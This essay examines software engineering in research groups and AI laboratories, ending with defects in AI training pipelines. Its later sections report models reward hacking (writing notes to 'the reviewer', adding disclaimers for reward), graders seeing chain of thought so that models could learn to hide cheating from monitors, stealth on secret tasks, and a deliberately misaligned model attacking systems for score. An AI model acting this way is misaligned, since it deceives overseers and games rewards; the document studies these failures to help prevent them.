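Self-image could affect what researchers count as real work. The remark about hardware and software is direct evidence that some scientists make this distinction. Lack of time is the obvious alternative explanation. Carver and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that researchers are under so much pressure to keep up with their own field that they have little time to follow software engineering. But a shortage of time may itself be a result of self-image. If a laboratory head thinks of programming as something to do over lunch, the schedule will not include a week for testing, and researchers who skip the tests will correctly say they had no time. A study that adjusted for available time could therefore underestimate the effect of self-image.

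Self-image is harder to separate from incentives when it comes to what earns credit, because credit is itself an incentive. In Segal's groups, people advanced by becoming consultants or permanent scientists, who then had juniors write software for them. In the essay *Scientific coding and software engineering*, Huang (2015), a software engineer who became a scientist, writes that there is little incentive to make code reusable once the paper is out. That lack of incentive alone could explain why the code is neglected, whatever people's self-image.

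Researchers sometimes change how they write software without changing profession, which helps separate the effect of self-image from other influences. Sutherland, Neang and Lee, in *Making Software Work Sustainable for the Academic Research Group*, followed a radio cosmology group for five years and an oceanography group for nine. The cosmologists remained researchers but took up unit tests, code review and automatic checks. They applied high standards to shared analysis code, software running on the instrument and code that a paper depended on, and much looser ones to exploratory notebooks. The consequences of a mistake can explain why the same person tests one program and not another, but a fixed self-image can't.

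Carver and colleagues' 2013 survey found a similar pattern across different people. Those who mainly wrote software for real users scored higher on almost every practice than those who mainly wrote it to publish papers. The gaps were especially large for defect tracking and regression testing. The first group may have scored higher because they see themselves more as developers, or because their users complain.

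Self-image could also influence whom people learn from. Hannay and colleagues found that scientists learn about software development mainly from peers and on their own. Segal argues that professional developers can also draw on magazines, meetings and online groups in their field, while scientists follow those of their own discipline. This makes scientists depend on nearby colleagues, who are often students or researchers on short contracts. Pertseva and colleagues interviewed one student who wanted to use Python but chose MATLAB because her adviser could help only with MATLAB. Another scientist learned Python because graduate students he respected recommended it.

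Training and access to skilled colleagues explain most of this without reference to self-image. Huang still designs programs the way she learned to as a software engineer, even though she thinks this is probably a disadvantage in her research. But training doesn't guarantee careful practice. A bioinformatics professor with a doctorate in computer science told Pertseva and colleagues that exploratory scripts sometimes went undocumented and got lost. He described his current work as talking to the computer rather than programming. These are only two people, but the professor's case suggests that the kind of work can override training.

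Self-image also affects engineering when researchers are embarrassed about being corrected. In the cosmology collaboration, criticism of someone's testing or documentation could make them defensive. One professor said that members took turns "being the bad guy", and a research scientist was relieved when others began to share that role. If people avoid review because it threatens their standing, defects that a colleague could have found will survive. One student in Pertseva and colleagues' study spent hours looking for a copying mistake that his adviser found once she saw the code.

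Seeing oneself as a scientist may not make correction more embarrassing, though. A physicist may mind criticism of her code no more than criticism of her spelling, because her reputation rests on her physics. Segal saw no reluctance to ask for help or share knowledge about software, and linked this to people's reputations not depending on it. Professional developers could well be more defensive about their code. Some reluctance to share code also has a practical cause, as researchers said they had to spend a long time cleaning it up first.

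### Whether self-image is a cause

None of these studies isolates self-image as a cause of poor engineering, or even shows a correlation, because none measures both how people see themselves and how many defects their code contains. Segal describes attitudes and practices, as do Pertseva and colleagues, but neither study measures correctness. Uwasomba and colleagues measure identity without measuring code.

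The strong version of the hypothesis, that researchers cannot adopt good engineering practices while they still see themselves as researchers, is probably false. The cosmologists are a counterexample, although Sutherland and colleagues did not quantify the improvement in the software and relied on participants' reports and the software's longevity. The oceanographers relied more on specialists, and created roles for people who focused on software, including a laboratory technician who gradually moved into programming. Their experience is compatible with a weaker version, that it helps to have some people who consider software their main job. But those people also had skills and time set aside for the work, which may be what made the difference.

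An easy first step would be to add a measure of code quality to a survey like that of Uwasomba and colleagues. Researchers could collect code samples from people who do and don't identify as research software engineers, and compare samples from people with similar training, time and funding. Any difference would still be ambiguous, because people who enjoy careful engineering may be more likely both to write tests and to join the profession.

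An experiment could deal with this problem. Researchers who code would all receive the same training, paid hours for software work and career credit, and their mentors would be equally skilled. The experimenters would randomly assign half of them to a programme that treats them as developers, makes each one the maintainer of a piece of software and gives them regular contact with research software engineers. The other half would spend as much time with mentors who present the same practices as part of being a good scientist. A questionnaire before and after would show whether the programme had changed how people saw themselves. If it hadn't, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of self-image.

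After a year, every participant would check a program in which the experimenters had planted defects. Assessors who did not know which group each participant was in would also examine the review records and tests for participants' own software. If the share of planted defects that participants find has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 63 participants in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 in each group.

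If the developers' group found more defects, laboratories would have a reason to change how they describe the job as well as how they fund it.

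## How AI laboratories write and maintain research code

Most of the evidence so far comes from universities, government institutes and scientific software companies. A large AI laboratory resembles all of these in some ways. It employs recent PhDs who write code to try out ideas and engineers who have run services for millions of users, and both groups often work on the same code. Little of that code is public, so outsiders have to rely on former employees' recollections, job advertisements and the companies' own accounts, and the companies have an interest in impressing customers and recruits.

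### One engineer's view of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked for just over a year. He describes one giant repository (a store of code and its history), written mostly in Python. It held both libraries that ten-year Google veterans had designed for heavy use and throwaway Jupyter notebooks by people who had just finished their PhDs. OpenAI did not enforce a style guide across the whole repository.

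The team doing a piece of work usually decided how to do it, and no central committee planned the code, so teams often solved the same problem separately. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues or running agents. The automatic checks on the main version of the code failed more often than he thought people would expect, and tests could take half an hour on graphics processors (GPUs) even when run in parallel.

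Duplicate libraries have some benefits. A defect in one of six libraries affects only the teams that use it, and different results from two of them could expose a mistake, as they did in Hatton's T2 experiment. But a repair to one library doesn't reach the others, and someone who moves code between teams may not realise that two similar functions behave differently.

This is one engineer's view, which French-Owen calls "my little window". He worked on products, including the coding agent Codex, so he saw less of model training. He attributes the untidiness to a shortage of tools and to OpenAI's growth from about 1,000 to 3,000 people in a year, and doesn't blame research culture. He compares OpenAI to the early Meta and credits internal teams with working hard on the problems.

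Another of his observations fits the research explanation better. A colleague told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive" who chooses what to work on, and he adds that people will probably neglect a problem they consider boring or solved. Maintaining tests for somebody else's code could easily be one of those problems.

### From a small experiment to a large run

French-Owen also describes how new ideas enter a model. A researcher changes the training algorithm or the data mix, runs a small-scale experiment and studies the results. If they look promising, the change goes into a bigger run, and good research managers bring many such efforts together. The work of a big run is mostly engineering a huge distributed system, and staff have to debug unexpected problems.

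Others can start to depend on code well before it is used in a big run. Under the German Aerospace Center's guidelines, a script leaves the lowest class as soon as someone other than its author uses it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck on how easily this can happen. When D'Oosterlinck wants a quick experiment in unfamiliar code, Codex reads the relevant discussions on the company's chat system, fetches colleagues' experimental branches (separate copies of the code for trying out changes) and copies the useful parts. It also chooses settings that would have taken D'Oosterlinck much more effort to choose. Codex writes notes with links to everything it found, so the copying is better documented than most. But a colleague who later finds a mistake in the original branch may not know that anyone copied code from it.

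Promoting the experiments that look best also favours defects that falsely raise scores. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 small experiments, and 10 of them test ideas that work. Another 10 contain a score-raising defect, perhaps one that lets the model see test questions during training. The laboratory promotes all 20, so these defects affect 10 per cent of all the experiments but 50 per cent of the promoted ones. If a defect falsely lowers the score, the researcher will probably drop a good idea and never look at the code again.

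The large training run tests changes a second time, and a false gain from an earlier test may disappear. But when a run combines many changes, it is hard to trace a disappointing result to any one of them, and removing them one at a time would mean repeating the run. French-Owen says that nearly every other expense at OpenAI was a rounding error compared with GPUs. Even a laboratory that can hire as many engineers as it likes may therefore be unable to afford the repeated runs.

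Products can develop from prototypes just as quickly. Three or four versions of Codex were circulating before OpenAI decided to launch one. A team of about 17 then built the product in seven weeks, including the software that runs the agent's code in isolated containers. French-Owen attributes the speed to a very experienced team, and he doesn't suggest that the containers were faulty. But seven weeks leaves little time to find defects that appear only under rare conditions.

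### Researchers, engineers and people who do both

Among the scientists in earlier studies, research and software engineering were usually separate professions, but Anthropic deliberately combines the two. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells applicants that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. About half its technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no previous experience of machine learning. In an older version of the page, *Join the team*, Anthropic wrote that the boundary between research and engineering "has dissolved with the advent of large models", and that all its researchers and engineers shared the title Member of Technical Staff.

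Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, compares six companies, mainly through their job listings and public statements.

| Company | How it divides research and engineering |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | One shared title, with engineers often the first authors of papers |
| OpenAI | Separate titles, but research engineers also advance the research |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineers build infrastructure and scale up algorithms, working closely with research scientists |
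| Meta | "Research scientist" can mean research or ordinary software engineering, depending on the team |
| Amazon | Applied scientists develop methods and write production code |
| Microsoft | A separate research division, with applied scientists in product teams |

Job listings describe the applicants a company wants, which may differ from what its staff actually do. Piskala argues that fluid roles shorten the path from research to product, but does not measure their effect on the code. Working in such roles could lead researchers to adopt testing, or engineers to put quick results ahead of it.

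People with the same job title can have different habits. An older Anthropic page describes applicants' experience as "strongly bimodal", and the company interviewed engineers and researchers differently. Anthropic also recruits specialists. One of its advertisements asks for at least five years of software engineering experience to build reusable research tools and help establish best practices, which is close to the job of a research software engineer. It also asks for rapid prototyping. Another advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, offers a single job under both titles, with work on all parts of the company's code and infrastructure.

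If researchers' self-image were a major cause of defects, laboratories with merged roles should have different defect rates from those with separate roles, other things being equal. Testing this would require comparable defect counts from several laboratories, and those laboratories would also differ in other ways.

### How much of the code AI writes

AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its main codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, the share was 25 per cent in October 2024, 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent in 2026, with human developers reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Google figures cover the whole company,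 of which Google DeepMind is a small part. But DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI systems that help to build their successors were a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These systems help with training and debugging.

Estimates of the share of Anthropic's code written by AI depend on which code is counted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was already writing 90 per cent of the company's code, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true for a minority of teams and that the average for merged code was nearer 50 per cent. Anthropic later gave a figure of 80 per cent, also for merged code only, while its leaders give 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The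 last two figures rely on different methods, but they suggest that AI writes an especially large share of the experimental code, which probably gets the least review.

In *Harness engineering* (2026), OpenAI engineer Lopopolo describes an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests, review comments and evaluation harnesses. Over five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 changes and produced about a million lines. That is around 670 lines per change and, at the reported 3.5 changes per engineer per day, over 2,000 lines a day for each engineer. Nobody could read that much carefully, and the team does not require human review. Agents mostly review each other's work.

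The team relies instead on automatic rules. Programs check the source code for forbidden connections between its parts, and Codex must validate data wherever it enters the system. Such rules could prevent many of the mismatched inputs that Hatton found in T1, but they could not establish whether a grader rewards the right answers. If the same model writes a program, its tests and its review, a mistaken assumption could go undetected in all three, as with the wrong heat constant in the earlier example.

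Lopopolo defends having few obstacles to merging code by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". When a test fails intermittently, the team often just runs it again. This approach is reasonable for a product whose users complain when it breaks, but it is riskier for a training pipeline, where a silent error may go uncorrected until after the laboratory has trained a model with it.

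Other teams keep people more involved. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes an approach that keeps humans fully accountable for every line that ships. At Google, Weale, Yang and Biernat let a model work unattended for 11 hours on a codebase with nearly 17,000 unit tests (*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). One part of the program became about 40 per cent faster in long sessions. The engineers shipped two of the model's optimisations and rejected four in review, so human review still mattered despite an unusually large set of tests. All these accounts come from companies that sell the tools, and none concerns model training.

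### What happened to review at one company

The best measurements come from a company that isn't an AI laboratory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a medium-sized maker of business software from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per active developer, including unmerged ones, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 in this increase to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

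| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total also grew, the number of unreviewed changes rose roughly ninefold.

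Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly across the company. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret it that way.

Anthropic describes a similar strain on reviewers. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. The company admits that line counts exaggerate the productivity gain. Claude now reviews every proposed change, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the defects behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That would be a valuable addition to human review, though it would have missed the rest. The test covered only defects that had caused an incident.

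### Why reverts may miss silent errors

Developers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, so silent errors rarely lead to reverts. The revert rate can therefore stay the same while silent errors become much more common. Suppose tests and users quickly expose every obvious defect, and developers revert those changes, but only a careful reader would notice a silent error. If output doubles and reviewers check each change less carefully, the share of changes with a silent error could double without raising the revert rate.

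| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a loud defect, all reverted | 20 | 40 |
| Changes with a silent error | 30 | 120 |
| Share of changes reverted | 2% | 2% |

Silent errors have quadrupled, but the revert rate hasn't changed. It would also be the same if automated reviewers had removed every silent error, so it doesn't show whether the code has become much better or much worse.

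Developers who notice a defect often repair it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that repairs per developer grew 2.6 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, but they could not tell whether the extra repairs were for old defects or new ones. They found no sign that AI-written changes led to an unusual number of repairs within two weeks. However, two weeks is a short time for research code, given that Chang's faulty protein structures stood for years.

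For a fairer test, the company could take a random sample of changes from before and after the rise in output and pay experts to look for defects without knowing which period each change came from. It could also plant known defects and count how many its reviewers catch.

### How laboratories compare with university science

These laboratories have several advantages over a typical university group, and each has a limit.

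| | University research group | Large AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Mostly researchers, many self-taught | Researchers, professional engineers and AI agents |
| Money for software | Often inadequate, according to developers | Plentiful, but repeating a large run is very expensive |
| Reuse | Many scripts serve a single paper | Many teams draw on the same repository |
| Users | Often only the author | Up to hundreds of millions for a product, but only staff for training code |
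| Outside inspection | Possible when authors share their code | Rare |

Professional engineers and money should reduce the defects that tests and good tools can catch. Reuse should help expose the rest, as it did for the Apache web server, but it also spreads a defect further before anyone finds it. Apache's many users also helped expose its defects, but the public uses an AI laboratory's chat service, not the code that trained the model. If a faulty grader makes the model slightly worse at a task, users see only the worse performance and cannot trace the cause.

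The similarities are mostly in the work itself. Nobody knows in advance what score a new training method should achieve, so the researcher has no test oracle for the number that matters most. Plans change as results come in. When French-Owen joined OpenAI and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, he was told there wasn't one, though the company later made one. OpenAI promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, much as universities reward findings.

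University groups lose knowledge of their code when students graduate. A company that triples in size has a similar problem, because most of the people working on the code weren't there when the older parts were written. After a year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70 per cent of his colleagues.

### Five predictions

If AI laboratories share the weaknesses of scientific software, their documented failures should follow certain patterns.

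1. The most serious defects will be silent. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer working with Claude found the cause in about two hours. A wrong score that looks plausible can influence decisions for months. This prediction fails if crashes and other obvious failures account for most of the serious harm.

2. People will find these defects late, and usually because a result conflicts with something outside the program, as in the divorce study. In a laboratory, the outside evidence might be a second implementation, a complaint from a user or a person reading transcripts. If the team's own automated tests catch most serious defects within days, the comparison with science is misleading.

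3. Defects will be concentrated where one team's code meets another's. A shared repository with duplicate libraries and copied branches gives people many chances to mismatch inputs, as the programmers in T1 did. The fair measure is the number of defects at these boundaries relative to the amount of code there, since a large system has a lot of boundaries.

4. The same kind of defect will return where nobody owns the check that should catch it. The revised version of SABRE, for example, had a new defect that again hid its weakness. Anthropic tells its staff that the right person to do something urgent "is probably you", which is a good rule for visible problems, but a check that has quietly stopped working doesn't look urgent. Repeat failures should be rarer where a named person or team maintains the check.

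5. Defects that make a model or method look better than it is will survive longer than those that make it look worse, because people search harder after a disappointing result. This is the hardest prediction to test from published incidents, which rarely give the date when a defect entered the code. A laboratory could test it from its own records by comparing how long each kind of defect lasted.

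## Defects in AI training pipelines

In 2019, a team at OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a cheerful tone. People rated samples of its writing, and the model earned more reward for the kind of text they preferred. During one run, it learned to produce the kind of text they would rate lowest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) attributes this to a reorganisation of the code that reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

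A reward with the wrong sign is still a valid number, so nothing crashed. It is less obvious why the text stayed fluent. The reward had two parts:

reward = rating − β × drift

A second model produced the rating by predicting what people would like. Drift measured how far GPT-2's choice of words had moved from the original version's, and β set the size of the penalty for drift. The penalty normally keeps the text natural. Ziegler and colleagues write that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same defect also reversed the sign of the penalty. Presumably, reversing the whole reward turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and reversing the penalty's own sign turned that bonus back into a penalty. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect.

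| Text | Rating | Penalty | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and pleasant | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent and offensive | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

Reversing the sign of the whole reward gives gibberish the highest reward, but if the sign of the penalty is also reversed, fluent and offensive text gets it instead. The raters could see the output while the team slept but could not stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving raters a way to do so, like the Andon cord that lets a Toyota worker halt the production line.

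"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that the design of its training system made defects hard to find. The system collected ratings, trained the rating model and trained GPT-2 all at once, so a defect in any of these tasks would break the whole process. The team often did not notice drops in rating quality until after a run. It planned to work in batches from then on so that it could check one component at a time.

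### Where a defect can enter a training step

Many defects are less conspicuous than this one, and they can enter at several points in the training cycle described earlier. When the task is to repair a faulty program, for example, the pipeline loads the task and starts an isolated copy of the program, and the model attempts the repair several times. For each attempt, the pipeline selects what to send to the grader, then turns the grader's score into a reward, often by comparing it with the scores of the other attempts. Many processors share the work of updating the model, and they combine their results before applying the change.

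| Stage | Possible defect | What developers might see |
|---|---|---|
| Loading tasks | The same prompts come up again and again | Normal training, on less varied data |
| Setting up the environment | Nobody can solve the task without cheating | Low scores, then surprisingly high ones |
| Selecting what the grader sees | The selection includes the chain of thought | Ordinary scores |
| Grading | The grader accepts wrong answers if the model sounds confident | Rising scores |
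| Calculating the reward | The sign is wrong | Strange text, but no error message |
| Combining results | Some processors' results are missing | Slightly slower learning |
| Applying the change | Some of the model's numbers never change | A weaker model |

These defects can all occur without stopping the program, because each stage still passes on data in the expected form. The average reward may even rise. Suppose that 90 per cent of tasks have a sound grader and the model's average score on them improves from 0.5 to 0.6. On the other 10 per cent, it learns to cheat and its average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The overall average rises from 0.47 to 0.63, and 44 per cent of that improvement comes from cheating.

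### Graders that could read the chain of thought

Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to see whether it is cheating. OpenAI found that a monitor with access to the chain of thought was very good at flagging a model's attempts to get around its tests. In the same training run, the model discovered two ways to cheat that affected nearly all of its environments.

The chain of thought can become less useful for detecting cheating if it affects the reward. Suppose a successful cheat earns 10 points and an honest attempt earns 6 on average, but the grader reads the chain of thought and deducts 5 points if the model mentions cheating. Cheating openly then earns 5 points, less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 10. Training could therefore teach the model to keep cheating and hide its intentions. Developers would see fewer mentions of cheating whether the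 model had stopped cheating or had only stopped mentioning it.

For this reason, some developers try to keep the chain of thought away from graders. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. The company did not always manage to follow this policy.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes three incidents. Unclear priorities, rather than a coding mistake, seem to have led to the exposure of Claude Opus 4's chain of thought. A later technical error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training.

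The largest incident involved Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk report that an error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Commenters on the Redwood Research post added that it had also affected 7.8 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

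In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research reports that OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. OpenAI discovered this by building a system to detect such exposure and scanning its past training runs.

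In its earlier post, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but it shows why disclosed cases, like retractions, are a poor guide to how common a defect is. The two companies may be better known for this mistake than others because they looked for it and published what they found. The incidents may also not reflect how careful a company is in general. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's argument for the safety of Mythos Preview did not rely much on the chain of thought, and thinks the company works harder on what its safety plan depends on.

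### How much harm the exposure did

Exposure changes what a model learns only if the chain of thought affects the reward. One reader of the Redwood Research post argued that it had not, because a grader of office work assesses whether the work is done, not the model's reasoning. Others replied that a grader with broader instructions would probably mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's report supports the reply. In some cases, the exposed text reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them, and Anthropic accepts that this would have put some pressure on the chain of thought. It does not know whether the effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning was significant.

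Tests of the affected models give mixed evidence. In one test, a model has to complete a secret task alongside its official one without a monitor noticing. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 26 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Opus 4.5. The drop is consistent with exposure having taught Opus 4.6 to leave such things out of its reasoning. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic interprets the change as the model getting better at stealth.

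Later models provide contrary evidence. A commenter on the post, citing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, said that the sharp fall in exposure after Opus 4.7 had no significant effect on success at secret tasks. Exposure could still have played a part, because a model can inherit habits from earlier ones. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training on reasoning written by previous Claude models, and if it did the same for Opus 4.8, that model could have learned reticence from its predecessors.

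Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This makes it unlikely that the model was encoding hidden information in its wording, at least in mathematics. It could still have learned to leave things out of its written reasoning.

OpenAI looked for harm from letting a grader see the chain of thought and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. A score for how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI got the same score when it retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without showing the grader the chain of thought, but it did not repeat this expensive experiment for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

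Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the exposure did no serious damage, and says it removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect, but both tests could have missed a small one. OpenAI found that graders that could see the chain of thought agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it agreed when their instructions differed slightly. If, for example, different instructions alone changed 3 per cent of scores, nobody would notice an extra 1 per cent from exposure.

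Small effects can add up in a large training run. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking might have processed ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in reinforcement learning. If chain-of-thought exposure affected 1.5 per cent of them and changed the score in 1 per cent of those cases, 1.5 billion tokens of training would still have rewarded the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. This may be more than researchers have used in almost any experiment on how quickly such training makes a chain of thought harder to monitor.

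OpenAI ran its own experiments, all but one of which had more affected samples than any of its released models. It found no substantial change in the features of the chain of thought it examined, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research is worried about rarer behaviour. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the exposed attempts, and the grader marks it down each time. That would be about 1.5 in 100,000 attempts overall (the review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the general score for following its reasoning stayed the same.

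Redwood Research puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 per cent. Even then, it thinks the chain of thought would probably reveal any attempt by the model to do damage. The more likely loss is early evidence that the model has bad goals. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this defect, because training on earlier models' outputs or rewarding pleasant-sounding answers could plausibly do more to make the chain of thought unreliable.

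### Whether a simple audit would have caught it

Redwood Research thinks that someone who read 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the 8 per cent exposure, if they knew to look for it. When 8 per cent of episodes are exposed, the chance that 100 random samples include at least one exposed episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98 per cent.

| Case | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
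|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, separate error | 0.01% (upper limit) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Someone reading 100 samples would have had a 98 per cent chance of noticing the problem in Mythos Preview's training, even if they overlooked half of the exposed samples. But they would almost certainly have missed the rarer error in Opus 4.6.

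An auditor can improve the chance of finding a defect by choosing samples carefully. If the exposed episodes, 0.01 per cent of the total, all fell within the last 1 per cent of training, they would make up 1 per cent of the episodes in that stretch, and 100 samples from it would have a 63 per cent chance of including one. To catch a defect confined to one environment, the auditor could take one sample from every environment. This would reveal any environment that always exposes the chain of thought, however rarely the pipeline uses it.

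Another method, also suggested by Redwood Research, doesn't require anyone to read the samples. The tester takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought and grades it again. If the grader can't see the chain of thought, the reward should stay the same. This is a metamorphic test, like swapping the temperatures of the two metal blocks. A language model used as a grader may score the same attempt differently each time, so the tester would also grade some unchanged attempts twice and check whether changing the chain of thought shifts the reward by more than regrading alone does.

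If a grader deducts points only when a model admits to cheating, replacing one harmless chain of thought with another will not change the score, and the test will miss the grader's access to the chain of thought. A tester should therefore also try inserting a confession. To detect access that does not affect the score, the tester could plant a unique phrase in the chain of thought and search for it in the text that reaches the grader.

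One commenter on the Redwood Research post called this kind of error a solved problem in software development. Developers can write an integration test, which checks that the parts of a system work together, and run it automatically before each release. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the exposure in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most faulty environments before use. Redwood Research is an outside group, however, and admits that it is speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic. It suspects that many groups were building environments and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. If so, the case fits the prediction that defects return when nobody is responsible for checking for them.

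### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

Anthropic later traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in the code behind its training environments (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). While investigating them, the company found other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time".

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both were forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn these habits again.

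Anthropic reviewed environments with an automated system, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. By the spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It had much the same problem as the software company whose developers doubled their output with AI.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying code and wrote a specification that every environment and reward now has to meet. Teams used the time to test and repair the environments they owned. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass review again before the company used it in training.

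During the freeze, the company flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and restored them only after repairs. This is a high rate for environments that had already been reviewed. But it is a share of environments, not training episodes, so it doesn't measure how much of any model's training was faulty. Some problems may also do less harm than others, since a task that nobody can complete may be less damaging than one that rewards cheating.

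The freeze didn't remove every flaw. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Earlier in the year, it had tested its automated monitor on realistic reward hacks, and the monitor detected about 90 per cent of them often enough to rate them as a severe problem. In one hack that it missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks and reviewers wrongly dismiss one correct warning in ten, the two steps together catch only 81 per cent. The true figure could be lower, since the test covered only kinds of hack that Anthropic already knew about.

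The month-long freeze is also evidence about Anthropic, which stopped work it could have continued and published an unflattering account of why. A university group that found a mess in its shared code would rarely have the staff to do the same. Still, as is usual in research software, the specification came late, after the company had used the environments to train several major models.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

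Anthropic also tested what flawed environments can do to a model. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In some, a model had already cheated during an actual training run. Reviewers had found the rest vulnerable during quality checks.

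The model learned to cheat in these environments and then behaved worse in quite different situations. In simulations, it took seriously harmful actions, including attacks on computer systems, to get a high score. Before this training, the model never made such attacks in the same simulations, and Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader, or when no misbehaviour would raise the score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its good behaviour in ordinary tests is still worrying, because a developer who relied on them could easily have missed the problem.

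This experiment is the clearest evidence that defects in training environments can cause harmful behaviour, since the researchers added the flawed environments deliberately and compared the model before and after. But it doesn't measure the harm in a normal training run, where most environments are presumably sound. Qi and colleagues present the experiment as a plausible picture of what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. Comparing the model with one trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of additional training. Repeating the experiment with flawed environments making up 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the total would show whether a small share does any damage.

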